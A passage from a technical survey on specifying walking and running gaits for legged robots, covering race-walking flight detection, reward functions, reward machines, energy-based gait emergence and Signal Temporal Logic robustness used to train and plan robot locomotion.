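In a separate test, the researchers measured flight at set speeds. The men's average flight time rose from 0.015 seconds at 11 km/h to 0.040 at 14 km/h and 0.044 at 15 km/h. The women's rose from 0.013 seconds at 10 km/h to 0.041 at 13 km/h and 0.050 at 14 km/h. Flight therefore starts to be visible at about 14 km/h for men and 13 km/h for women. Most of these athletes are walking under the rule, even though the duty-factor test classes them all as running.

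Judging was easier in the laboratory than in a race, where athletes bunch together and block the view. But a race judge knows that a red card may end an athlete's competition, and may be more cautious than a viewer at home.

### Replacing the eye with a threshold

Attempts to detect flight electronically go back to the 1990s, when an inventor put pressure sensors in shoes. The governing body rejected them as too heavy, too large and not accurate enough, according to the Victorian Race Walking Club's *The Racewalk Electronic Detection System*. The current candidate weighs less than 15 grams, attaches to the shoe and uses an accelerometer to find when the foot lands and leaves the ground. Its developers' slides, *The Race Walk Chip*, give the formula:

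loss of contact = (swing time − ground time) / 2

Since ground time is β · T and swing time is (1 − β) · T, this equals (½ − β) · T, the flight-time formula above. The chip measures each leg's duty factor and converts it to milliseconds. The conversion is exact only if both feet spend equal time on the ground. In one of the slides' examples, 13 milliseconds pass between the left foot leaving the ground and the right foot landing, but the figure converted from the left leg's duty factor is 8.5 milliseconds because the left foot stays on the ground longer than the right.

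The developers propose a limit of 10 milliseconds, averaged over ten strides of one leg. Exceeding it on either leg counts as half a foul, and a full foul is a red card. Because of the averaging, a walker with one stride at 16 milliseconds and an average of 6.5 gets no foul. For 2026 they planned to set the chips to 50 milliseconds to imitate human judges. That is close to 48 milliseconds, where the curve Hanley and colleagues fitted to their data reaches three viewers in eight.

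Organisers tried the chip alongside judges in Madrid in June 2025 and at the World Race Walking Team Championships in Brasília in April 2026. *WA Team Walks* (Track & Field News, 2026) described it as still "not formally approved" in Brasília, and World Athletics had not sanctioned it by June 2026. Human judges still made the decisions at the Asian Games later that year. *Why Priyanka Goswami was disqualified from Asian Games marathon racewalking* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes four red cards, two for loss of contact and two for a bent knee. The chip does not check the knee, so judges would remain even if World Athletics adopted it.

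With a 10-millisecond limit, athletes would have to slow down a great deal unless they found a new technique. The men in the study averaged 15 milliseconds of flight at 11 km/h, and the winner of the men's half-marathon in Brasília averaged about 14.5 km/h. Athletes might find such a technique, since Hanley and colleagues had not asked anyone to avoid flight. A coach with 60 years in the sport argues for a 30-millisecond limit on the Victorian Race Walking Club's site and fears that a limit of 10 could end race walking.

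The dispute is about validation, as defined earlier. The chip's developers want athletes to strive for constant contact and treat the 10 milliseconds as a margin for doubt. The coach accepts a short flight as part of modern race walking. Both sides can accept the rule as currently worded because nobody has to specify how much flight is acceptable. Using a threshold would be more consistent than judging by eye, but someone would have to choose it.

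### Gait costs that follow a clock

A robot's training score needs its numbers from the start. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, specify gaits for Cassie, a two-legged robot, through the timing of each foot. The designer supplies the fraction of the stride that a foot should spend in swing, which is 1 − β, and the offset between the feet. A clock φ runs from 0 to 1 during each stride. The score for one foot is

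−S(φ) · F − (1 − S(φ)) · V

S is 1 when the foot should be swinging and 0 when it should be standing, and it changes gradually between the two. F grows from 0 towards 1 with the force on the foot, and V does the same with the foot's speed. The score therefore falls when the foot presses on the ground during swing or moves during stance. The same formula applies to the second foot, with its clock shifted by the offset.

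An offset of one half gives walking or running, depending on the swing fraction. An offset near zero gives hopping, and values in between give a two-legged gallop. Skipping needs four phases per stride instead of two. Siekmann and colleagues trained a controller for each gait in simulation, in 24 to 36 hours and without recorded motion to imitate, and the gaits worked on the real robot. A single controller could also hop, gallop, run and walk on command, and in one test it went down five stairs in a running gait without vision sensors.

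The formula covers only timing, so other terms had to set the robot's speed and heading and discourage jerky movements. Timing was also not enough to define hopping when one controller had to learn several gaits. Some controllers walked unevenly or stuttered when told to hop, so Siekmann and colleagues added a penalty for keeping the feet far apart. Timing alone would not rule out PhoneBot's lopsided walk, with one foot always in front, because its feet could still land exactly half a stride apart in time. For Cassie, a separate mirror term in the training algorithm encouraged the two legs to move evenly.

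The stance cost requires only that the foot be still, not that it push on the ground. Gravity normally supplies the force, but a robot hanging from a gantry could get a perfect gait score by moving its feet at the right times. The clock also keeps running after a shove. If the robot has to put a foot down early to avoid falling, its score drops, even though an observer would approve of the step.

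### Rules about which feet are down

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, replace the clock with a sequence of events. They use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and changes the score accordingly. Its inputs are four true-or-false values, one for each foot of a four-legged robot, that record whether the foot is on the ground. The automaton for a trot has two states:

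- From state A, move to state B when only the front-left and back-right feet are down.
- From state B, move to state A when only the front-right and back-left feet are down.

Any other combination leaves the state unchanged. At each step the robot receives an ordinary walking score for following its commanded velocity smoothly, and a change of state multiplies that score by 1,000.

The controller receives the automaton's state as an input because the current contacts alone do not determine which pair of feet should come next (the section on what a reward function cannot express gives a proof for alternation). DeFazio and colleagues compared their method with versions that lacked the state, including one that received the last 12 time steps instead. The version with the state needed less experience to learn each of the six gaits they tried. All six gaits, including two that they describe as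 new to the literature, worked on a real Unitree A1 robot on a concrete walkway.

A bonus for every change of state favours faster and faster steps. DeFazio and colleagues therefore made the automaton wait a commanded time between changes, which was 0.12 to 0.24 seconds for the trot. They list stride length, body height and foot height as properties that future work could specify.

The trot automaton also doesn't specify the duty factor. A two-legged version would wait for "only the left foot down", then "only the right foot down", and repeat. Walking and running both satisfy it, because each passes through those two poses in turn. The automaton doesn't restrict what happens between the poses, so the robot could even hop twice on its left foot before changing to the right, although it would collect its bonuses more slowly. This freedom is useful after a shove, because the automaton can wait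 for a late step, while a clock would keep advancing. Temporal logic, the subject of the next section, can specify both the order of the contacts and the time allowed for each.

### Regions of joint space

A textbook on human walking describes the gait cycle by the positions of body parts, for example that the swinging foot passes the standing one. Harnack, Lüth and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking*, turn such phrases into mathematics for a compass walker, a simulated robot that consists of two straight legs joined at the hip. Four numbers describe its state: the angle of each leg from the vertical and the speed at which each angle changes. Each number can be positive or negative, which divides the possible states into 2⁴ = 16 regions. Normal walking passes through only four:

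1. The standing foot is ahead of the hip and the other leg swings forward from behind.
2. The swinging leg passes the vertical.
3. The hip passes over the standing foot while the other leg keeps swinging forward.
4. The swinging leg moves back towards the ground, lands and becomes the standing leg.

As Harnack and colleagues explain the score, the robot gets +1 for staying in this cycle, moving to the next region or entering the cycle from outside, and −1 otherwise. But their printed formula does not list staying in the same region as a permitted case, so anyone who implemented it literally would penalise the robot at nearly every time step of a good walk.

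Harnack and colleagues trained 15 controllers with each of four scores. All four rewarded distance and penalised falls and jerky control. Adding the region score or a score for forward movement produced longer walks, and adding both produced the longest. The region score alone gave the most consistent distances between runs. The benefit of combining them is odd, because a compass walker that follows the cycle always moves forward. The result is about how easily the controller learns and does not show that the two scores together define walking better.

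The signs of the angles do not fix their size, so a one-centimetre shuffle passes through the same four regions as a long stride. The compass walker also has no knees and no torso to hold upright, and the simulation lets its swinging foot pass through the floor. One leg takes over from the other at the instant of landing, so the duty factor is exactly one half and walking cannot be distinguished from running. Harnack and colleagues acknowledge that more complex robots may be harder to describe. For PhoneBot, which has thirteen joints, the signs of the angles and speeds alone would give 2²⁶, or about 67 million, regions.

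### Letting the gait emerge from energy use

All three methods assume that someone should choose the gait. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, argue that a robot will find a suitable gait if it has to move at a given speed and use little energy. Biologists have explained the gaits of horses in a similar way. The score for their four-legged robot is

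−20 · |v − c| − s² − w² − 0.04 · P + 20 · c

where v is the forward speed, c the target speed, s the sideways speed, w the rate of turning and P the mechanical power of the twelve motors (torque times joint speed, added up). A robot that stands still scores zero, as in Bohlinger and Peters's formula. No term mentions the feet.

Fu and colleagues trained one controller for each of three speeds, and each controller produced a different gait. The real robot's feet landed in the same order as the simulated robot's. For comparison, they hard-coded each gait in a conventional controller.

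| Target speed | Gait that emerged | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, in the air for about half the stride | 90.7 | 93.9 |

They also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, v² / (g · h), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The number accounts for body size, and animals of similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The robot's values for the three gaits were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to those at which sheep change gait (0.05, 0.30 and 1.10).

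Without the energy term, Fu and colleagues got controllers that tapped their feet very quickly, which could burn out real motors. Even with it, every controller trained on perfectly flat ground ended up with an unnatural and unstable gait. The natural gaits appeared only when the simulated ground was slightly uneven. When one controller had to learn all speeds at once, it found only the walk and the trot, and trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy, so Fu and colleagues had to start its training from the three separate controllers. Training may therefore miss a gait even when low energy use favours it.

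Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, test the idea on rougher ground with a newer four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their score has only two parts, following the commanded velocity and saving energy. Limits on torque, joint speed, body tilt and similar quantities are handled separately. The further the robot exceeds a limit, the less credit it gets for that moment and what follows. The controller also receives a map of the ground. The table shows the effect of changing one part at a time, with a conventional score for comparison. Cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance travelled. The last column refers to the limit that the robot broke most often.

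| Training set-up | Cost of transport | Time steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits, energy term and map | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Without the energy term | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Without the limits | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| With added rules for foot timing | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Conventional score with gait terms | 0.64 | 13.3% |

The robot trotted with the energy term and bounded without it. Bounding used about four times as much energy but coped with harder terrain. Adding rules for how long feet should stay in the air and how many should touch the ground increased energy use and made the robot worse at handling hard terrain. Without the limits, the controller exploited the simulator with movements that a real robot could not safely make.

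These results support leaving the footfalls unspecified when the aim is to travel using little energy. So does the behaviour of Fu and colleagues' robot on loose planks. Its footfalls stopped repeating, so under a strict gait definition its successful crossing would have counted as a failure. Most of this evidence comes from four-legged robots. For two legs, Fu and colleagues cite a 2006 calculation by Manoj Srinivasan and Andy Ruina that produced both walking and running, but it modelled the body as a single point on weightless legs. Work on gait changes continues for both kinds of robot. *GaitSpan* (2026) extends a humanoid's walking to running, and *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) concerns adaptation to different terrains.

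Minimising energy use gives the wrong gait when people want one that isn't the most efficient. A person who wanted to save energy at 14 km/h would run, and race walkers walk at that speed only because of the rule. Low energy use doesn't guarantee an upright body either. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so holding a joint still counts as zero power in these formulas, however hard the motor works. A robot could keep its torso bent forward at 30 degrees for a whole walk without any direct penalty. Both groups dealt with posture separately. Kordos and colleagues limited body tilt, and Fu and colleagues ended the attempt when the body pitched by more than 0.2 radians, which is stricter than the 0.3 radians in the set S.

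## Writing gait requirements in temporal logic

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities measured over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004 to check continuous signals, such as those a simulator produces. A single STL formula can combine a limit on posture with an order of footfalls and a deadline for each.

### Building a formula

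The smallest STL formula is a predicate, such as θ < 0.30, where θ is the tilt of the torso in radians. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates at one moment. Two operators cover a window of time that starts a seconds from now and ends b seconds from now:

- always[a, b] φ means that the formula φ holds at every moment in the window.
- eventually[a, b] φ means that φ holds at one or more moments in the window.

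If a formula has no time window, the operator covers the rest of the trajectory. The formula for the set S from the first section is therefore "always θ < 0.30".

Temporal operators can be nested. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* gives an example from circuit testing. The absolute value of a signal must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger fires, the absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

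The same pattern suits a robot that somebody shoves. The following formula accepts the quick recovery that S excluded:

always ( θ < 0.60 and ( if θ ≥ 0.30 then eventually[0, 0.5] always[0, 1] θ < 0.30 ) )

Whenever the tilt reaches 0.30 radians, the robot has half a second to get back below that limit, and must then stay below it for a second. A robot that stays tilted at 0.35 radians fails, and so does one that falls and gets up again, because its tilt exceeds the 0.60 maximum as it falls. Someone still has to choose the 0.60 maximum and both durations.

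Footfalls need only two more predicates. Let L mean that the left foot is on the ground, and R that the right foot is. A first definition of walking could then have three parts, all of which must hold:

- always (L or R)
- always eventually[0, 1] (L and not R)
- always eventually[0, 1] (R and not L)

The condition "L or R" rules out flight, and the other two require each foot to be the only one on the ground at some moment in every second. Together, the three conditions accept the two-legged walk in the last section's table and reject the run, the hop and the robot that stands still.

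Small changes to the formula can let a robot pass without taking a step. Suppose the formula instead required that whenever either foot stands alone, the other does so within a second. A robot that keeps both feet planted would pass, because neither foot would ever stand alone and the requirement would never apply. Neither version rules out marching on the spot, so a full specification would also need a condition on speed.

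### Robustness

A verdict of true or false does not show how close the robot came to the limit. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate this with two signals that both meet the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One barely meets it, and a little noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas define robustness as the size of the disturbance that a signal can absorb before the verdict changes. They also give rules for computing a conservative estimate of robustness from the parts of the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restate these rules for STL.

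| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| θ < 0.30 | 0.30 − θ |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
| always φ | The smallest value of φ in the window |
| eventually φ | The largest value of φ in the window |

Suppose the tilt limit is 0.30 radians and a sensor takes five readings.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
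|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.18 |

"Always within the limit" has a robustness of −0.04, the smallest margin, so the robot broke this requirement by 0.04 radians. "Eventually within the limit" has a robustness of 0.20. If the fourth reading had been 0.22, the smallest margin would have been the 0.05 at step 3. The robot would then have met the "always" requirement, and sensor errors of less than 0.05 radians at every step could not have changed that result.

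When a formula joins conditions on different physical quantities with "and", its robustness is the smallest margin, regardless of units. If a robot is 0.05 radians inside its tilt limit and 2 newton-metres inside its torque limit, the robustness of the combined formula is 0.05. The torque then doesn't affect the robustness until it comes within 0.05 newton-metres of its limit. Designers therefore rescale the margins before combining them.

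The margin also does not reflect differences in timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must be positive at some moment in a window. One is positive for much of the window, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window ends. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same peak. The problem is worse for foot contacts, which are either true or false and so have no peak to measure.

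Donzé and Maler therefore add a measure of time robustness, which is how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. For "always (L or R)" and an even gait with a stride of T seconds, it works out as

time robustness = (duty factor − ½) · T

Time robustness here is the flight-time formula from the last section with its sign reversed. If the two-legged walker in that section takes 0.7 seconds per stride, its time robustness is 0.07 seconds. A race walker who is in the air for 0.04 seconds at each step has a time robustness of −0.04 seconds. The chip in the race walker's shoe therefore measures, in effect, how badly the athlete violates a temporal-logic formula.

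### Replacing the minimum with a soft minimum

Robustness turns a formula into a number, but for "always" that number is awkward to train on because, like the margin for S in the first section, it depends only on the worst moment. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) notes that nested minima and maxima can leave many of the derivatives at zero. *GradSTL* (2025) adds that the minimum and maximum functions are not differentiable everywhere. A method that uses derivatives to improve a trajectory then has little to guide it.

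The usual remedy is a smooth approximation. The Boltzmann soft minimum is a weighted average in which smaller margins count for more:

soft minimum = Σ z · exp(−βz) / Σ exp(−βz)

The sums run over the margins z, and β (unrelated to the duty factor) sets how strongly the average favours the small ones. With β = 10, the violation at step 4 gets 55 per cent of the weight, but the other four readings still raise the result to about +0.02. The smoothed score is therefore positive, which indicates success, even though the robot broke the limit.

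| β | Soft minimum of the five margins |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.102 (the ordinary average) |
| 10 | +0.024 |
| 20 | −0.019 |
| 50 | −0.039 |
| Exact minimum | −0.040 |

The error shrinks as β grows, and in this example the sign is correct from about β = 14. But no single value of β gives the correct sign for every window, because a longer window can contain more good readings to outweigh a bad one. With one margin of −0.04 and 29 margins of 0.15, the soft minimum at β = 20 is about +0.03.

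The Boltzmann version can also raise the score when the robot leans further. If the robot leaned by 0.15 radians at step 1 instead of 0.10, its score at β = 10 would rise slightly, from 0.0236 to 0.0251. This happens because the new margin of 0.15 is still well above the weighted average and carries more weight than the old margin of 0.20 did.

Engineers accept these errors in training because the score only has to indicate which changes are improvements. At β = 10, leaning less at either step 3 or step 4 raises the robot's score. A designer can still use the exact formula to judge the finished controller. Raising β makes the score more accurate but brings back the flat slopes. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common compromise of starting with a smooth approximation and sharpening it towards the end of training.

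Reinforcement learning can work without derivatives of the score, but smoothing still helps, because a smoothed score usually changes when the robot improves any margin, not just its worst one.

When a false report of success would be dangerous, designers can choose an approximation that errs in the other direction:

cautious minimum = −(1/β) · ln Σ exp(−βz)

For the five margins and β = 10 this gives −0.099, well below the true −0.04. The result is never above the true minimum, and it falls short by at most ln(m)/β for m readings, a bound given in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019). *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) pairs this minimum with a smooth maximum that is never above the true maximum, so a positive score guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the exact formula.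 But good behaviour can get a negative score. A robot that holds its tilt at 0.20 radians for all five steps has a margin of 0.10 throughout but scores −0.06.

### Planning with a formula while the robot walks

In *Robust-Locomotion-by-Logic*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use the cautious minimum on Cassie, the two-legged robot from the last section. Their controller is not learned. Fifty times a second, a planner calculates where the feet should go, how long each step should take and how the centre of mass should move, for the current step and the next two. It predicts the movement with the pendulum model described earlier.

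The formula combines a recovery condition with a limit on where the feet may land. The recovery condition requires the robot's centre of mass to pass over the standing foot eventually, during the last planned step, at a speed close to that of steady walking. The other condition keeps every foothold inside the edges of the treadmill. The formula uses "eventually" because a backward shove can stop the body from passing over the foot in the current step. An earlier planner from the same group required the body to pass over the foot in every step. A plan that meets the recovery condition leaves the robot able to stop within three steps, so within the model the robot's starting state is viable.

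The planner searches for the movement that maximises smoothed robustness minus a small penalty for effort. If no movement satisfies the formula, the planner can still return the one that violates the formula least. In simulation, Cassie withstood stronger disturbances with this planner than with a similar one that had no STL formula. Gu and colleagues also tested the real robot by pulling on its body and by putting it on a platform that moved like a ship's deck.

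As printed, however, the formula can never have a positive robustness score. It expresses "over the standing foot" as p ≥ 0 and p ≤ 0, where p is the forward distance from the foot to the centre of mass. The score for that pair is the smaller of p and −p, which is at most zero. A positive score, and the guarantee that comes with it, would require a small tolerance around p = 0. Even then, the guarantee would cover only the pendulum model's prediction, and the real robot may behave differently.

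Cassie's planner evaluates its formula on a predicted trajectory. Reinforcement learning uses the formula during training to score what the robot has just done, and the finished controller runs without it.

### Training a four-legged robot on gait formulas

In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Barkour, Google's four-legged robot with twelve motors, to produce one controller that follows a commanded velocity and changes its gait with speed. They used the Froude number to set the boundaries between gaits, with 0.15 for the change from a walking trot to a trot and 0.74 for the change from a trot to a bound. For Barkour's leg length of 0.41 m, these values correspond to about 0.78 and 1.73 m/s, and they set the boundaries at 0.7 and 1.7 m/s.

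The safety and tracking formulas apply at every speed. The safety formulas limit each motor's torque to 18 newton-metres, limit the body's roll and pitch, and set a minimum height for the centre of mass. Early in training, another safety formula requires at least two feet on the ground. The tracking formulas limit the errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Each speed range also has formulas for its gait.

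| Gait and commanded speed | What the formulas require |
|---|---|
| Walking trot, up to 0.7 m/s | Diagonal legs move nearly together. When two feet are down, they are mostly a diagonal pair. Three or more feet are down at some recent moment. |
| Trot, 0.7 to 1.7 m/s | The same two conditions on diagonal legs. Exactly two feet are down for at least a minimum share of the time. |
| Bound, above 1.7 m/s | The robot spends a minimum share of the time in the air, on its front feet only and on its hind feet only. Time on all four feet stays within a range. Diagonal pairs are rare. The front pair and the hind pair each land at least once. |

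Many of these conditions concern shares of time, which gives them a margin that a single contact lacks. If a robot has to be in the air for 20 per cent of a time window and manages 15 per cent, its margin is −0.05, and a slightly longer flight would raise that margin.

The value of an ordinary STL formula depends on future states, but a training score must be available at each time step. Atasever and colleagues therefore apply every formula to the last 30 time steps, or 0.6 seconds, which is roughly one stride of a slow walk. The controller receives only 15 steps of sensor history, so its score can depend on events that are no longer in its input. A later section explains why this makes learning harder, and why an "always" with no time limit is harder still to learn.

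### Fitting the thresholds

The formulas above include limits and minimum shares but give few numbers for them. Parametric STL uses letters in place of the numbers in an STL formula. A designer writes a template such as "always |pitch| ≤ c" and then finds c from examples of good behaviour.

The examples came from three specialised controllers, one for each speed range. Atasever and colleagues recorded 50 ten-second trajectories from each and discarded the first two seconds, while the robot was getting up to speed. They set upper limits on errors at values the controller stayed below nearly all the time, for instance 99 per cent of it. They set minimums, such as the one for body height, near the bottom of the recorded range. The torque limit comes from the motors rather than the recordings.

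The score for each moment is then

w₁ · tanh(safety) + w₂ · tanh(tracking) + w₃ · tanh(gait) − effort

Each of the three words in brackets stands for the soft minimum of that group's margins. The tanh function maps any number to between −1 and 1 so that no group can dominate the others, and the weights lie between 1.0 and 1.3. Because the score adds the groups, a robot with excellent safety and tracking but a very poor gait would still get at least 0.7 before the effort penalty. Although the gait formulas are written as requirements, the robot can trade them against speed in training.

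### Right speed, wrong gait

Atasever and colleagues compared their controller with three alternatives. One switches between the specialists according to the commanded speed. Another learned from Barkour's original hand-written reward function, and the third from a reward function that a language model wrote as code, using a method called Text2Reward. They tested each at nine speeds, with 20 ten-second attempts per speed. An attempt counted as a success if the average speed, excluding the first second, was within 15 per cent of the commanded speed.

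| Commanded speed | Intended gait | STL formulas | Switching specialists | Hand-written reward | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 m/s | Walking trot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 to 1.6 m/s | Trot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 m/s | Bound | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 m/s | Bound | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 m/s | Bound | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 1.9 m/s and above, every attempt by the Text2Reward robot ended early because it fell or broke another of the simulator's limits. The robot with the hand-written reward stayed up but missed the commanded speed at 2.0 and 2.1 m/s.

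All four methods kept to the commanded speed equally well up to 1.6 m/s, but this table does not show which gaits the robots used. The Text2Reward robot used the wrong gait at 1.3 and 1.6 m/s, and the robot with the hand-written reward reached 1.9 m/s without bounding. Only the controller trained on STL formulas showed the intended gait throughout.

The problem was more visible in a follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), which also trained robots without prescribing a gait. Two of these robots met the speed criterion in every attempt at all nine speeds, but even at 0.3 m/s they used something like a bound, moving their legs rapidly and bouncing up and down.

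At 0.3 m/s, the STL controller walked with the intended gait but used more energy, with a cost of transport of 2.1 compared with 1.1 for the hand-written reward. Atasever and colleagues warn that very low speeds inflate this measure because the robot covers so little ground, but that applies to every robot at the same speed, so it doesn't explain the difference. The walking gait doesn't explain it either, since the specialist walked correctly with a cost of transport of 0.9. Above 1.7 m/s, the STL controller used less energy, with a cost of transport of 1.1 to 1.2 compared with 1.4 for the hand-written reward.

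### How long the window should be

Atasever and colleagues also varied the length of the window. Windows of 10 steps or more reliably produced the intended gaits. Windows of one and five steps did not, although the robot kept to the commanded speed in every attempt with the one-step window. Short windows can fail because a gait has several phases. The formulas for bounding, for example, require some time in the air, some on the front feet only and some on the hind feet only, and no robot can do all three within one or two time steps.

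A long window also has a drawback, because the score for "always" depends on the worst moment in the window. A stumble lowers the score until it leaves the window, even if the robot has already corrected it. In the follow-up, Atasever and colleagues used formulas written by language models (covered in a later section), and one robot's success rate for speed fell from 100 per cent with a 10-step window to 44 per cent with a 20-step window.

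The choice of window mattered most when the robot had to change gait while moving. The table gives the success rate for each gait change, averaged over four pairs of speeds.

| Change of gait | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking trot to trot | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Trot to walking trot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trot to bound | 66% | 15% | 16% |
| Bound to trot | 5% | 89% | 41% |

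No window length worked well for both entering and leaving a bound. A robot trained with 10 steps usually got into a bound but almost never out of it, while one trained with 20 steps had trouble getting into one instead. Atasever and colleagues suggest a window that adapts to the gait change in progress. The formulas may also contribute to the problem. They describe each gait once the robot is in it, and when the commanded speed crosses 1.7 m/s, the requirement switches at once from mostly diagonal pairs to hardly any. A robot in the middle of a change can satisfy neither set of requirements, and no formula describes a good transition.

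All of this took place in simulation. Atasever and colleagues also tested the controller on ground they had not specifically trained it for. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts going down a 5-degree slope but only 9 of 20 going up. On shallow stairs, it succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts going down and 4 of 20 going up.

### Where the thresholds and the gait labels come from

The thresholds come from earlier controllers, so the formulas define a trot as movement about as level, diagonal and accurate as the trotting specialist's. If the specialist pitched forward, the fitted limit on pitch allows the new robot to do the same. The data do not show whether trotting requires that lean or this controller just happened to have it. Atasever and colleagues trained the specialists with a revised hand-written reward, so the choices in that reward carry over into the formulas meant to improve on it.

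The fit is weakest for bounding. The specialist bounded reliably only between 1.5 and 1.8 m/s, and the specification calls for a trot in most of that range, below 1.7 m/s. Even so, the new controller bounded at 2.0 m/s, which none of the specialists could do. The requirements on how much time the robot spends in the air and on each pair of feet evidently remained useful beyond the speeds from which their numbers were taken.

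Percentile limits also fit poorly with the word "always". If a limit sits at the 99th percentile, the specialist breaks it at one moment in a hundred. If those moments were scattered at random, about a quarter of 30-step windows would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which lowers the figure, but the specialist would still violate the formula some of the time. In the follow-up, Atasever and colleagues drop any formula that the specialists violate at more than half of the moments tested. This removes requirements that are far too strict but keeps those that are too loose.

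Atasever and colleagues labelled gaits "right" or "wrong" by watching videos of each robot and judging whether its legs moved in the intended gait. Their numerical measures were energy use, survival and average speed, not the robustness of a gait formula. An independent judgement is useful because a robot trained on a formula for trotting ought to score well on that formula even if the formula doesn't describe a trot.

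But the people who watched the videos had also designed the formulas, and some differences between gaits are hard to see. A walking trot should have no flight phase, and most viewers in Hanley and colleagues' race-walking study missed flight phases as long as two of Barkour's time steps. Because the simulator records every contact, the researchers could also have checked the same attempts against the exact formulas and examined the cases where the results differed from the viewers' judgments.

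## Turning a specification into a reward, and how learning exploits the gaps

A written requirement for walking usually lists conditions that must all hold, such as following the command, staying upright and continuing to step. For most reward functions, the designer instead chooses a measurable quantity for each condition, turns it into a number, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Even the controller trained on temporal-logic formulas in the last section used a score of this kind.

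### Two reward functions for humanoids

Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) looked for a reward function that would train Digit, a commercial humanoid robot, to stand, walk and recover from shoves while constraining it as little as possible. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, they describe training a controller, watching what it did wrong and adding a term to the reward. When the reward had terms only for speed, heading and tilt, the robot followed its commands by jumping with both feet together, so they added a term for foot contact.

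The table shows their finished list next to one from *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, in which Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained the MIT Humanoid to run in simulation. The numbers are weights.

| What the designer wants | Digit | MIT Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed | 0.15 forwards, 0.15 sideways | 10 |
| Commanded turning | 0.10 | 5 |
| An upright torso | 0.20 | 5 |
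| Steady body height | 0.05 | 2 |
| Walking instead of hopping | 0.10 for having one foot down | – |
| Unhurried steps | 1.0, at each landing only | – |
| Sensible leg positions | 0.05 for foot direction, 0.05 for foot position | 1 |
| Quiet arms | 0.03 | – (arms fixed) |
| Smooth movement | 0.10 for body acceleration, 0.02 for changes of command | −0.001 and −0.0001 for changes of command |
| Low torque | 0.02 | −0.0001 |
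| Staying within motor and joint limits | – | −0.01 and −10 |
| Not falling | The attempt ends | −100, and the attempt ends |

The weights in the two columns are not comparable. Almost every Digit term is a curve that equals 1 for perfect behaviour and falls towards 0, so its weight is the most it can contribute. Without the landing term, the Digit weights add up to 1.02 per time step. The MIT penalties have no upper limit, so a weight of −0.0001 on squared torque may be trivial or severe, depending on how much torque the motors produce.

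PhoneBot's list from 2026 is longer than either of these but has the same main ingredients.

Each term measures something easier to compute than what the designer wants. For example, Digit earns the foot-contact reward whenever exactly one foot has been on the ground at some moment in the last 0.2 seconds. This grace period allows for the part of a walking step when both feet are down. But it also lets Digit hop with both feet and still collect most or all of the reward, if one foot lands a fiftieth of a second before the other. Training did not produce this kind of hopping, either because it was never tried or because it offered no advantage. Of the five fixes for hopping that van Marum and colleagues tried, this term was the most reliable.

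The landing reward is the number of seconds the foot was in the air, minus 0.4. Without it, the robot stepped too often. Van Marum's group could not tell whether such faults came from the reward formula or from a search that had not reached the best possible score.

Adding the terms also lets a robot earn much of the reward while ignoring its command. Suppose the user asks for 1 m/s and Digit stands still on both feet. It loses nearly all of the forward-speed and foot-contact points, but it can keep about 0.77 of the total 1.02. Walking earns more than standing still only if it loses less than 0.25 in the other terms, such as acceleration and torque.

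Some gaps became visible only on the real robot. When commanded to walk at 1 m/s for ten seconds, Digit averaged 1.13 m/s. It used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's controller. It also stomped, and the reward has no term for the force of a footfall. Van Marum's group suggested adding one in the next version.

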